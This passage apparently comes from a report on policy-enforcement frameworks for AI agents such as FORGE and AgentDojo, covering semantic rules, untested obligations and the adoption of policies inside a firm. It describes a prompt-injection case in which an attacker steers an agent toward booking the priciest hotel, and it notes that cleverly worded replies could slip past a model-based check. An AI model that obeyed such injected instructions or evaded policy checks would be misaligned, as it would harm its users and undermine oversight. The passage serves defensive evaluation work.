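FORGE has the same weakness when a policy concerns meaning. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks a man's personal agent when he is free. The draft reply mentions his doctor's appointments and his stress over a failed pitch. A FORGE rule uses a model to check whether the reply gives reasons for his absence, and FORGE rejects the draft. The next draft gives only times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model could miss a cleverly worded reason. Another of their rules, by contrast, forbids anyone to share an unreleased project's results without a vice-president's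 approval. That rule depends only on whether the graph contains the approval, so rewording the request doesn't get around it.

### Duties and waivers

These experiments mostly test permissions and prohibitions. AgenticRei covers all four kinds of policy, but Joshi and colleagues give worked examples and timings and don't test how an agent behaves under the policies. None of the experiments above measures whether an agent fulfills an obligation before its deadline, or whether it stops treating something as an obligation after a waiver. Palumbo and colleagues list time-bounded obligations as a future extension of FORGE.

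Some of the tests come close to testing obligations. AgentSpec can run a preset action, such as increasing a car's following distance, but the software performs the action itself, so the agent has no obligation that it could fail to meet. Another FORGE demonstration makes scanning a condition for publishing: a programming agent can't publish code until security scanners have checked every recent edit. If the agent never tries to publish, FORGE doesn't require a scan until the unchecked changes exceed 1,000 lines, and then it only blocks further edits.

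A proper test of obligations would give an agent other work, trigger a duty partway through, and record whether the agent performed it on time. It would also include cases where the agent's message fails to arrive, to check whether the system wrongly marks the duty as discharged. To test waivers, it could cancel some pending duties and check whether the agent still performs the rest. Attack success rates can't replace these tests, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score without performing any of its duties.

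### From a benchmark to a firm's own rules

A benchmark supplies much that a firm would have to produce itself. In FORGE's test with the merger plans, every file had a security level and every recipient had a clearance, but nobody has labelled anything in the small firm's shared folder. Benchmark policies also tend to come from one author, so the tests provide little evidence of what happens when an owner and an office manager issue conflicting rules.

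Hand-written policies can miss cases even on the benchmark they were written for. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a highly rated Paris hotel under a certain price, and an attacker tells the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. FORGE's provenance rules allowed the attacker's booking in a few runs, because the hotel was in a trusted catalogue and no rule compared its price with the user's limit.

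A firm could learn more by running its policies on its own work for a month in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, and having someone review each refusal. This would show how many ordinary tasks the rules would have stopped. The firm would have to keep its existing safeguards in place during the trial, and it would still need to write tests for rare events. For example, if no legitimate request to send customer data to a court came up that month, the records would not show whether a rule wrongly blocks such requests.
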